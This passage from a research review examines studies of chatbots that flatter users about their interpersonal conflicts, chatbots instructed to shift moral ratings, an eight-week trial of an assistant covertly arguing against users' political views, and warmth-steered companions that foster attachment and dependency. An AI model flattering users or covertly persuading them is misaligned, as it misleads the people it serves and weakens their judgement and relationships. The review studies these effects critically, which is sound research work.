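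| Clearly disapproved | 19% | 3% |
| Took no clear stand | 68% | 72% |

Counted this way, the models approved about twice as often as people did, though two small models approved no more often than people. The difference in criticism was larger, with people openly disapproving in almost one answer in five and the models in about one in thirty. Someone who takes a quarrel to a chatbot will usually get neither praise nor blame, but is much less likely to hear that they behaved badly than if they had asked people.

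The human advisers were mostly strangers on Reddit. Professional columnists answered only 39 of the 3,027 questions, and for most of the rest the human answer was the comment with the most votes. Shaoshuai Meng, a life scientist at Peking University, objected in a letter to *Science* that such answers may not reflect real social life, where people flatter each other too. Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026) that the comparison was fair because many people treat AI as a neutral outsider, and that the result held when they used judgements from paid online workers instead. They accepted that nobody knows whether close friends would differ from chatbots more or less than strangers do. Simanaitis (2026) quotes the exchange in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*.

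### Judging a real quarrel

In two of the three experiments, participants imagined being the writer of one of four Reddit stories. GPT-4o had judged that each writer was not in the wrong, but Reddit users had disagreed. In one story, a man announces his wife's six-week pregnancy at his brother's house at Christmas, three weeks after his brother's wife has had a miscarriage. Participants then read a reply saying that the writer either was or was not in the wrong. Answering as the writer, they rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right. They also rated their willingness to repair things, by saying how far they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make it better, and change something about themselves.

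The third experiment is the closest to Tom's case. In it, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. Half talked to a version instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the others to a version instructed to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both versions had to be polite and empathic, and neither could suggest an action such as apologising unless the user asked about it.

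| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Each figure is the difference, in points on a seven-point scale, between people who got the agreeable reply and those who got the disagreeing one. Each difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

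The effects were between one and a half and three times as large for imagined conflicts as for real ones. This makes sense, since people who have just read a story about a stranger have little to go on besides the chatbot's reply, whereas people who lived through a quarrel already have a view of it. For real conflicts, the margins of error imply effect sizes of about *d* = 0.6 for feeling in the right and 0.25 (small) for willingness to make amends. Users of the agreeable chatbot still scored, on average, slightly above the middle of the scale for willingness to make amends.

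Cheng and colleagues chose conflicts about which people's opinions should be easy to change. They kept only about half of the people they recruited, those who had been through something very similar to one of four low-stakes, ambiguous situations, such as leaving a sibling off a party list. A chatbot would probably have less influence on someone who had clearly done something terrible or nothing wrong.

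A friendly tone made no difference to how people judged themselves. People trusted a reply less if they thought it came from an AI, but it affected their judgement as much as the same words from a supposed human. So an agreeable friend might do as much harm as an agreeable chatbot with the same message, and any extra risk from chatbots would come from how often they send it. People who saw their adviser as more objective were more strongly affected by its agreement. In the live chats, similar shares of people spontaneously described the agreeable chatbot (7%) and the disagreeing one (8%) as objective or unbiased, although both were instructed to take a side.

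### Agreeable compared with neutral

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) got a different result in an experiment with 1,099 people, reported in a footnote to *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than people who had used a neutral one, and they were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and two of them, Cheng and Lee, also led the *Science* paper.

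The researchers ran the experiment to explain a finding from their three-week trial, in which users of a sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives by the end than users of a neutral one. The footnote does not support the possible explanation that the sycophantic chatbot had turned its users against the people they were quarrelling with.

The sample was large enough to make the result informative. If half of the participants used each chatbot, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.17. It could easily have missed a smaller effect, but it would almost certainly have detected one as large as Cheng and colleagues found on people's sense of being in the right.

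The results may conflict because the two teams compared the agreeable chatbot with different things. Cheng's other chatbot condemned the user. Ibrahim's wrote a reply without instructions to take a side, and a second step then removed any remaining validating language. In Cheng's live chats, people rated how far they were in the right at about 5.2 after talking to the agreeable chatbot and about 4.2 after talking to the critical one. The critical chatbot caused the whole difference if the same people would have said 5.2 without a chat, and the agreeable one caused it if they would have said 4.2. Cheng and colleagues took these ratings only after the chat, so we can't tell from their data which case is closer to the truth.

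Other experiments suggest that both agreement and criticism contribute. In the study of political opinions by Rathje and colleagues, which did have a control group, a validating chatbot made attitudes more extreme by about as much as a questioning one made them less extreme. In a smaller experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people discussed a personal situation once with a chatbot. Those who used a sycophantic chatbot rated it higher than others rated a neutral one for giving them confidence and clarity about what to do next (*d* = 0.39). Agreement therefore seems to have some effect of its own, although participants in the second experiment were rating the chatbot's support, not their own conduct.

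Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, but caution that when they tried out neutral replies, people often took them as implicit approval. If Tom expects a telling-off and gets a balanced list of considerations, he may well conclude that he did nothing very bad. A comparison between sycophantic and neutral chatbots would then understate the effect of agreement, because both would reassure people to some extent. A group that talked to no chatbot would help, but neither of the reported comparisons includes one.

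The other explanation is that the two teams measured different things. Cheng and colleagues asked people about themselves, and Ibrahim and colleagues asked about the other person. People can blame themselves less without blaming the other person more. Suppose Tom's companion tells him that anyone would have fallen asleep after a week like that. He may now feel that he did nothing wrong and owes no apology, yet think no worse of his friend and still understand that she was hurt. His answers to Cheng's questions would look worse than before, while his answers to Ibrahim's would stay the same.

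In the live chats, fewer than 10% of the agreeable chatbot's messages raised the other person's point of view, far fewer than the critic's. Cheng and colleagues suspect that this narrows users' attention to themselves. If so, users should become worse at taking the other person's perspective, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign of that. The critic may also be a poor guide to how a neutral chatbot would compare, because a chatbot instructed to show that the user was wrong will naturally bring up the person they wronged.

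The difference in comparison groups has more evidence behind it than the other explanation, though both may be right. A single experiment could distinguish between them by asking people who had used a neutral chatbot Cheng's questions.

When Cheng's team fed the live conversations to ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5, the models approved of the user's actions about as often as the agreeable chatbot had, so the experiment roughly compares a standard 2025 assistant with a stern critic. It suggests that a more critical assistant would make people more willing to apologise, whether or not they should. For the imagined conflicts, Reddit users' verdict gives some reason to think the critic was right. In the live chats, the critic condemned everyone, including people who may have done nothing wrong, so some of the extra willingness to make amends was probably misplaced.

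### From intending to apologise to apologising

Moral judgement, as defined here, includes acting on what one sees, but none of these experiments recorded whether anyone apologised. The questions about repair concern what a person should do, so Tom could strongly agree that he should apologise and still put it off until it became too awkward to mention.

Cheng and colleagues came closest to observing behaviour when they asked people to write to the other person in the conflict, which takes more effort than ticking a box. Among those who had read the disagreeing reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the agreeable one.

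However, according to Cheng and colleagues' description of their methods, these messages came from the experiments with imagined conflicts. Participants wrote as a character in a story to an imaginary recipient, and they sent nothing. The instructions also required them to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, so the message partly restated the verdict they had just reached. Someone apologising to an imaginary sister-in-law doesn't risk an angry reply, as they would with a real one. The analysis was also exploratory.

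In the live chats, where the conflicts were real, people wrote only about their impressions of the chatbot. A follow-up a month later asking whether they had made amends would have been hard to interpret, because some of these past conflicts had presumably been settled already. The researchers also told everyone at the end that the chatbot's stance was an assigned role and not a real judgement of them, which was right but may have undone some of the effect.

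The effect on real apologies may be smaller than the effect on opinions. In the live chats, the difference in willingness to repair was about half the size of the difference in feeling in the right, so some of the influence was lost between judging the conflict and deciding what to do about it. Pride, embarrassment and the other person's mood also affect whether people go on to apologise. But that decision is often close, and a small push either way might determine whether Tom picks up the phone. Cheng told Stanford (2026) that she worries people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations, but one conversation can't test for that loss.

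### Chatbots that set out to change moral views

A chatbot can influence moral judgement by giving advice as well as by agreeing with the user. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel et al., 2023) provided early evidence of this. ChatGPT gave contradictory advice on whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and people's judgements tended to follow whichever advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. They also underestimated how much the advice had influenced them.

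*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such effects last. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated eight situations from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), including one in which a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the situation again. Four of the conversations were about the situation itself, and the other four were about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

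When the discussion was about the situation, the chatbot had instructions to change the participant's rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5, for a stricter view if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5. Forty-seven of the participants rated the situations again about two weeks later.

| What the chatbot did | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
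| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Talked about something else (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The change lasted for two weeks, though the results leave open whether it grew. Teng and colleagues say it did, and their effect sizes rose from between 0.7 and 1.6 right after the chat to between 1.0 and more than 2 after two weeks, but the ratings at those two times did not differ significantly. That the change lasted is notable because, in earlier work Teng and colleagues cite, people who had conformed to a group's opinion drifted back within about three days.

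The effects on punishment were weak and inconsistent. The chatbot slightly shifted participants' ratings of how severely the wrongdoer should be punished, but overall the shift had disappeared two weeks later. When the researchers looked at each direction separately, the only significant change was that people the chatbot had pushed towards a stricter view gave higher punishment ratings at two weeks. If participants' moral values had changed, we might expect their views on punishment to change as well. Perhaps the chatbot mostly changed how people used the immorality scale, though Teng and colleagues point out that it was meant to influence only the immorality ratings, and that punishment involves a separate judgement.

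With so few people, the size of the effects is very uncertain, especially for the 26 who heard arguments for a stricter view. Some of the change could also be ratings drifting back toward the average. People who give an unusually high rating tend to give a lower one next time, because part of any extreme rating is chance, and unusually low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. The chatbot always argued in the direction the ratings would have drifted anyway. The control rounds averaged high and low ratings together, so any drift there would mostly cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. Talking about pets is still a weak control, because five minutes of thinking about the manager and his relative might moderate someone's view without any persuasion. A neutral conversation about the same situation would have been a better control.

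The chatbot also behaved very differently from a sycophantic companion. It argued against whatever the participant had said, and participants liked it about as much as the one that chatted about pets. The experiment is therefore evidence that a chatbot with a goal can move people's moral ratings, which matters if a company or government chooses the goal. It is weaker evidence about Tom's companion, which has no goal beyond going along with him. The participants were judging strangers rather than themselves, and at the follow-up they rated the same eight situations again, so the lasting change was in their verdicts on those particular cases.

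## Do effects on judgement grow with repeated use?

Trials lasting between five days and eight weeks have found little sign that a chatbot's effects on judgement build up. People do feel closer to a chatbot and better understood by it over time. But in the main trial of agreeable chatbots, which lasted three weeks, people who used an agreeable chatbot ended up no less humble about their beliefs than people who used a neutral one. All of these trials could have missed slower changes, and they measured beliefs and feelings far more than how people judge their own conduct.

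An effect can last without continuing to grow. Suppose each conversation with his companion moves Tom one point towards thinking that he did nothing wrong. If half of the accumulated shift wears off before the next conversation, the total levels off at two points. If only a tenth wears off, it levels off at ten. If a share *r* of the shift survives until the next conversation, the total approaches 1/(1 − *r*) times the effect of a single one. The true total would be lower, because someone who is nearly convinced has little further to move. Researchers therefore need to find out how quickly the effect of one conversation fades and whether further conversations add to it.

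### How fast one conversation wears off

Teng and colleagues shifted people's moral ratings with five-minute chats, and the shift had not faded two weeks later. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people twenty moral dilemmas and used the answers to estimate separately how far each person leaned towards keeping moral rules and how far towards producing the best overall outcome. A week later, each person discussed all twenty dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from rules or from outcomes. Each chatbot strengthened the leaning it argued for and did not change the other. Two weeks after the discussions, the effect had faded somewhat.

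Immediately after the discussion, the two groups differed by *d* = 0.90 in how much they leaned towards rules and by 0.98 in how much they leaned towards outcomes. After two weeks the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, so roughly 60% to 75% of the effect remained. In a second experiment, the shifts carried over to opinions about social and political policies.

The "repeated interactions" in Lyu and colleagues' experiment were about fifty exchanges per person on one occasion. Participants also faced the same dilemmas each time, so they may simply have remembered the arguments. The experiment does suggest that, for anyone who talks to a chatbot every few days, a moral shift can last until the next conversation, but it doesn't show whether that conversation would add to the shift. The chatbots in the experiment also taught a doctrine, which Tom's companion does not.

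### Feeling understood without the effort

Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the main long-term danger of an agreeable chatbot is that users may turn less to friends and relatives, who could correct them when the chatbot misleads them. The researchers ran three short studies to test whether a sycophantic chatbot could have this effect.

The first study asked 228 people what they would want from a conversation about a personal problem. Those who imagined talking to someone close to them cared more about understanding and care (*d* = 0.77) and about having their strengths recognised (*d* = 0.64) than those who imagined talking to an AI. The two groups did not differ in how much they wanted practical advice or new perspectives.

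In the second study, people rated a sycophantic chatbot higher than a neutral one for giving them confidence and clarity. They also rated it higher for understanding and care (*d* = 0.54) and for recognising their strengths (*d* = 0.73), which they had wanted from friends, but no higher for information, which they had wanted from an AI.

The third study bears on correction. Each of 592 people named a friend, partner or relative they would normally turn to, discussed their problem with a chatbot, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, people expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (*d* = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26). Both effects were somewhat larger when the person named was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

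Ibrahim and colleagues infer that being understood without effort raises the standard by which people judge their relationships. Tom's sister would need to hear the whole story of the exhibition, and she might interrupt or ask why he hadn't set an alarm. After half an hour with a companion that understood his side at once, calling her could seem like hard work. However, these effects on what people expect are small, and people often expect a conversation to go worse than it does.

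### Twelve conversations in three weeks

To test whether such effects accumulate, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited a sample of American adults that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI or no AI, and analysed data from 1,364 of them. Participants with an AI had up to twelve conversations, four a week, each at least seven turns long. They chose from sixteen topics on which uncritical approval could do some harm. Each topic involved something possibly unwise that the participant had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

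The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral one.

| Outcome | Difference (*d*) | Beyond chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the AI's advice relative to that of close friends and family | 0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Time spent with others | −0.03 | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | No |
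| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | No |
| Rating oneself above particular people in one's life | 0.11 | No |

The sycophantic group in the first row still preferred friends and family to the chatbot, but their preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than the neutral group's. This difference appeared early and then stayed about the same, so it isn't evidence that the effect grows with use. A couple of conversations may have been enough to produce it.

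Feeling understood by the chatbot was the only measure taken after each conversation that rose over the three weeks. It rose in both groups, but it started higher and rose faster with the sycophantic AI. This is a change in emotional comfort. After each conversation, people in the sycophantic group also reported a stronger intention to act on the advice than the other group, and a content analysis found that their chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others. Together, these two findings are the trial's closest evidence of a moral effect. But the intention to act did not strengthen over time, and people who intend to follow bad advice may not do so.

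The sycophantic group's lower satisfaction with their social lives is harder to interpret. It averaged 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group, and the researchers had registered the measure in advance as exploratory. People saw others just as much as before and felt about as understood by them. The neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, while in the sycophantic group this gap was only 0.13 points. The narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction, which is consistent with the chatbot having raised people's standards. However, the gap was not randomly assigned. Someone who had a bad month with their family would probably report both a narrow gap and low satisfaction, whatever their chatbot was like.

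These results don't show that anyone's judgement got worse. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that asking for more advice is a change in use, while lower satisfaction with relationships is a reported outcome, and neither can be used as a measure of the other. Tom could rely less on his sister and still be right about his friend. The worry is that he would have fewer chances to find out when he was wrong.

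### What the null results rule out

With about 340 people in each group, the trial's margin of error is at most about 0.15 either way, so even a small effect (*d* = 0.2) on intellectual humility or on rating oneself above the average person is unlikely. A small effect on rating oneself above friends and relatives is still possible, because the estimate there is 0.11.

These results also limit how large a cumulative effect could have been. If each of the twelve conversations had lowered humility by 0.02 and none of the loss had worn off, the total would have been 0.24, which the trial would probably have detected. A loss of 0.005 per conversation would have totalled 0.06, too little for the trial to detect. At four conversations a week for a year, that same loss would add up to about 1.0, a very large effect. This assumes that none of the loss wears off and that later conversations lower humility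 as much as the first, which seems unlikely, but three weeks of data cannot exclude it.

People in the sycophantic group also felt no more certain of their perspective after each conversation than those in the neutral group. They felt more certain than people who had used the challenging AI, but this could be because being challenged made people less certain. The one-off political experiments did find that validation raised certainty, so the effect may depend on the topic. Perhaps people are already so sure of their own side of a family quarrel that validation can add little.

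A questionnaire about humility can miss overconfidence, because overconfident people may sincerely report that they are generally ready to admit they may be wrong. Tom could describe himself as open-minded and still be sure, on no good evidence, that his friend is overreacting. The null result could also be due to two opposite effects cancelling out. Research on human relationships that Ibrahim and colleagues cite found that feeling understood makes people humbler about their beliefs, while flattery might do the reverse. The researchers interpret the null result as a missing benefit, because the chatbot made people feel understood without the gain in humility that tends to follow when another person makes them feel understood.

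The measure of time spent with others has a similar gap, since people can see their friends as often as before but stop telling them about their quarrels.

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search the logs of this trial for messages that asked the chatbot for a verdict, an interpretation, a decision or a ready-made text on a personal matter, rather than for help thinking it through. Such requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic AI, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the neutral one. A chatbot that takes sides, whether for or against the user, may lead people to treat it as a judge. But the trend over the three weeks was almost the same in all three groups (*p* = 0.99), so these requests did not grow faster with the sycophantic AI than with the other two.

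### Does it matter if the chatbot remembers?

In the three-week trial, the chatbot had no record of earlier conversations. Many real companions remember their users, and a chatbot that had Tom's history might influence him more. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested something close to this. For five days in a row, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, with a set topic each day. For one group, the chatbot was given no information about them. For another, it was given summaries of the previous days' conversations. For the third, it was given a profile drawn from a long questionnaire that everyone in the study had filled in beforehand.

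Personalisation made little difference. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, by about 0.15 points, and came to rate it as more competent and useful. They also grew more willing to take its advice. People whose chatbot remembered them did not feel closer to it, or grow closer faster, than people whose chatbot started afresh each day. At first, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice (*d* of −0.35 and −0.41). By the end of the study, all three groups found it more acceptable than before to share intimate information with a chatbot.

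These daily increases are the best evidence that repetition by itself has an effect, but it mostly affected people's opinion of the chatbot. It is reasonable to trust an adviser more when it keeps being helpful, but this becomes a problem for epistemic judgement if people also trust it when they shouldn't. Akbulut and colleagues tested for that too. After the last conversation, participants thought of unusual uses for a household object, with suggestions from an AI. Some suggestions were impossible, and participants believed that their bonus depended partly on avoiding those. People who had used a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others. Those whose chatbot had remembered them accepted slightly more of the plausible ones (*d* = 0.17), but this result was exploratory and might not remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

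Memory did not make people more gullible, at least about household objects. We can't tell from the test whether five days of use made them more gullible, because participants took it only once, after everyone had used a chatbot. An impossible use for an object is also easier to spot than a bad reading of a friend's message, since people can check it against what they know of the object.

The most worrying finding Akbulut and colleagues report is that participants became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, except in the group whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a file feels more like a machine, and so replaces a human adviser less easily. Their figures are less clear than this account. After the study, adjusting for initial comfort, comfort with asking friends was 0.62 points below comfort with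 asking the chatbot. That gap could have opened because participants warmed to the chatbot, even if they felt no differently about asking friends. The questionnaire group did end up more comfortable asking experts than the group with no personalisation (*d* = 0.29), but the difference for friends was not significant after correction. Every group used an AI, so the trial can't show how five days of dwelling on relationship problems without one would have affected these answers.

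The chatbot with memory also used only what people had told it, whereas some of the companion software Feng and colleagues examined stores the model's own inferences as well.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports the longest of these trials to measure a change in beliefs. The researchers built a general assistant and had people use it for four weeks, until it was familiar. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of two versions for another eight weeks. One version was instructed to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation gave it a natural opening. The other, ordinary version had no such instructions. At the end, some users of the ordinary version had a single conversation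 with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open argument. Timing explains part of the difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open argument within minutes, but many people had last encountered the hidden persuasion days or weeks before the final survey. The effect of hidden persuasion was larger, at about 0.10, among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic in the day before that survey, though people who happened to talk about the economy that week may differ from the rest.

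The weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect of the hidden persuasion. It had no detectable effect in any of the seven surveys, and the estimates were close to zero. People whose earlier chats suggested that the topic would come up most later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats suggested it would come up least, but they didn't change their minds any more. People who trusted the assistant may have changed their minds more than those who didn't (0.060 against 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

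This is only partly reassuring about companions. The hidden persuader raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered it. Tom brings up the quarrel himself, and his companion agrees with him, whereas the persuader argued back. The persuader trial shows that rare, brief influence has little effect after two months. In the three-week trial, by contrast, the chatbot agreed with people in every conversation, so too little exposure can't explain why their humility and certainty didn't change.

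Velez and colleagues also tested a stronger treatment before the main trial began. They paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which either praised social media or gave a balanced account of it. The praise shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. The effect faded at about the same rate as in the experiment on moral dilemmas. Effects that fade this slowly could in principle build up if the conversations were frequent and on the same subject, as when people talk to a companion about a marriage or a difficult boss. None of these trials tested years of conversation about the same person.

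### From weeks to years

The participants in these trials were paid. In the three-week trial they earned about $12 an hour plus a $10 bonus for finishing, and 84% of those with a chatbot completed all twelve conversations. Payment keeps people talking who would otherwise have stopped, but it cannot create the attachment of someone who uses an app because they want to. The averages therefore describe ordinary recruits and could hide harm to the judgement of a small group of devoted users. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for one such pattern and found no sign that people with weaker social ties, or with more trust in AI advice, were affected more on the main outcomes.

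The trial's topics probably made sycophancy matter more than it would in everyday chat. The chatbot's lack of memory, and the use of a general model (GPT-4o) instead of a companion people had chosen, may have made it matter less. In a further study by the same team, most people picked the sycophantic chatbot when they could choose, and people who choose it may also be more open to what it says.

Studies of actual companions fill few of these gaps, because they have mostly examined other questions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games, but the trial measured social health. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year, but it measured well-being, and only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey. Those who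 didn't answer may have been doing much better or much worse than those who did.

*LLMs as Oracles* covers a longer period, using chat histories that 52 people donated from ChatGPT or Claude, with about 140,000 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Over time, people asked for a verdict or decision in a larger share of their personal questions. For a given person, the odds that a personal question took this form rose by about 40% a year, which would raise a share of 50% to 58% in one year. Requests to interpret oneself or somebody else, such as "Does this text mean that she is upset?", rose most steeply. Requests for a range of options became rarer.

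This is the clearest sign that belief offloading grows over years, but it has no comparison group. The chatbots improved greatly over the same period, so people may have asked harder questions because the advice had got better. Cheng and colleagues also recruited only people who now use AI regularly for personal matters, which would tend to select those whose use had grown. Requests for verdicts stayed flat as a share of all messages. A smaller survey, reported in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), points in the same direction as the histories. Its 114 participants rated their own dependence on AI higher after more than a year (an average rise of 0.39 standard deviations), while both their good and bad feelings about AI weakened.

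People can ask an AI for more verdicts over time and still be able to reach their own. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that studies of repeated use track whether people rely on an AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason well alone. It describes one study of chess players who had AI feedback on their games, in which whether they improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to use the feedback. Skill is easier to measure in chess than in personal judgement because each game has a result. A test of personal judgement would start by taking the chatbot away. This is feasible, since regular ChatGPT users in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) accepted $40 a week to give up AI for two weeks. However, that experiment studied their social lives, and only 3.2% of the conversations it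 collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

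## Does the comfort of a companion last?

People feel less lonely after talking to an AI companion, but the relief seems to wear off within a day. Most trials lasting a few weeks have found no lasting improvement in loneliness or well-being. Year-long studies link heavier use to slightly worse outcomes, but they can't establish whether companions make people lonely or lonely people use companions more. Hardly any of this research measured judgement, but comfort gives people a reason to come back, and when they do, they may also ask the companion who was in the wrong in a dispute.

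### Fifteen minutes of company

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that companions comfort people. In one experiment, people rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after spending 15 minutes on a randomly assigned activity.

| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 |
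| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to a stranger | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot and the stranger helped about equally (*d* of about 0.25 for both), while the change after YouTube could be due to chance. The groups were small, with 32 to 58 people each. The researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits, mostly for failing a confusing comprehension question, but the results held when they put those people back in.

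A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, tested what the comfort depends on. It compared three chatbots that ran on GPT-4 with different instructions. A caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, and an assistant that avoided emotional responses lowered it by 2.1. A chatbot that would only help with sums, unit conversions and grammar made no difference. People's ratings of how heard they felt were 71, 25 and 12 out of 100, respectively, and these ratings accounted for more of the difference in loneliness than how well the chatbot conversed. Participants might have guessed that the researchers wanted an improvement, but the benefit also appeared in a further experiment that asked about loneliness only afterwards.

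To see whether the relief builds up, De Freitas and colleagues had people talk for 15 minutes a day for a week to a companion that remembered earlier conversations. A control group only answered the loneliness questions. On average, people were 5.9 points less lonely after a conversation than before it. But before each day's conversation they were about as lonely as the control group, so the previous day's relief had apparently worn off. Loneliness fell gradually over the week in both groups. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%, against 14%), though including them gave similar results. De Freitas's later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, calls the relief "acute rather than durable".

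Brief relief can still be worth having, especially late at night when nobody else is awake. It just isn't a cure for loneliness.

### After a few weeks

UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-term university students. Every day, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted with Sam, a bot the researchers had designed as an ideal supportive friend, and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. Sam improved students' mood more than the journal did. But 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person and by about 2% in each of the other groups.

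Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to show empathy in return to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the trial, suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. The trial didn't test that explanation directly, and De Freitas's review points out other differences. The human pairs had briefly met face to face, and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also introduce you to other people.

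*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), the 21-day trial that compared a companion with word games, had a similar result. Using the companion for at least ten minutes a day had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. If the 183 participants were split about equally between two groups, the margin of error is roughly ±0.3 in *d*, so the trial could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

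Participants who saw the companion as more humanlike also said that it had affected their relationships more. But they were not randomly assigned to see it that way, and people who readily see a mind in a chatbot may also be more inclined to say that it affected their relationships.

At least one trial found a benefit. De Freitas's review describes a six-week study in which students who had a wellness-oriented companion ended up less lonely and with better general well-being than students without the app. Since the comparison group got nothing, some of the improvement may have come from expecting to feel better or from having a daily routine.

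### Turning up the warmth

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot that tries harder to form a relationship does people more good. The researchers found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama 3.1, a language model, that corresponded to relationship-seeking behaviour such as joking, expressing feelings, talking about itself and taking an interest in the user. They could make the model warmer by adding this pattern or colder by subtracting it, which let them compare five levels of warmth much as a drug trial compares doses.

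They randomly assigned 2,026 British adults to one of these levels for four weeks. Participants talked with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday, and 89% finished. Random assignment also determined whether people discussed personal and emotional matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot could draw on their earlier conversations.

At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had fallen to 4 points. The warm versions also improved people's mood slightly more, but this benefit shrank over the month.

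Attachment did not fade in the same way. People who used a warm version felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. They were also more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, but felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks went by. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the warmest put some people off.

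At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had only one conversation with it, 28% did. The researchers didn't assign people to the two studies at random, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

Kirk and colleagues interpret these results using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. In 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. The researchers estimate that if 20 people used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. They call the pattern a sign of dependency, but it is much milder than an addiction. It is identified from changes in a person's ratings over four weeks, and many people feel sad when a daily activity ends.

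Warm chatbots did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health compared with cold ones. The difference was −0.02 standard deviations for emotional health (margin of error −0.10 to 0.06) and 0.05 for social health (−0.04 to 0.13), so any average benefit from the extra warmth must be very small. The trial had no randomly assigned group without a chatbot, so both kinds could have helped or harmed people to the same extent.

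People who discussed emotional matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.09 standard deviations). Compared with people who had only one conversation, the politics group had improved and the emotional group had not changed. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may take the place of something more useful without doing direct harm. It is unclear why discussing politics for a month would improve emotional health, and this comparison is also between groups from two different studies.

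### A month with ChatGPT

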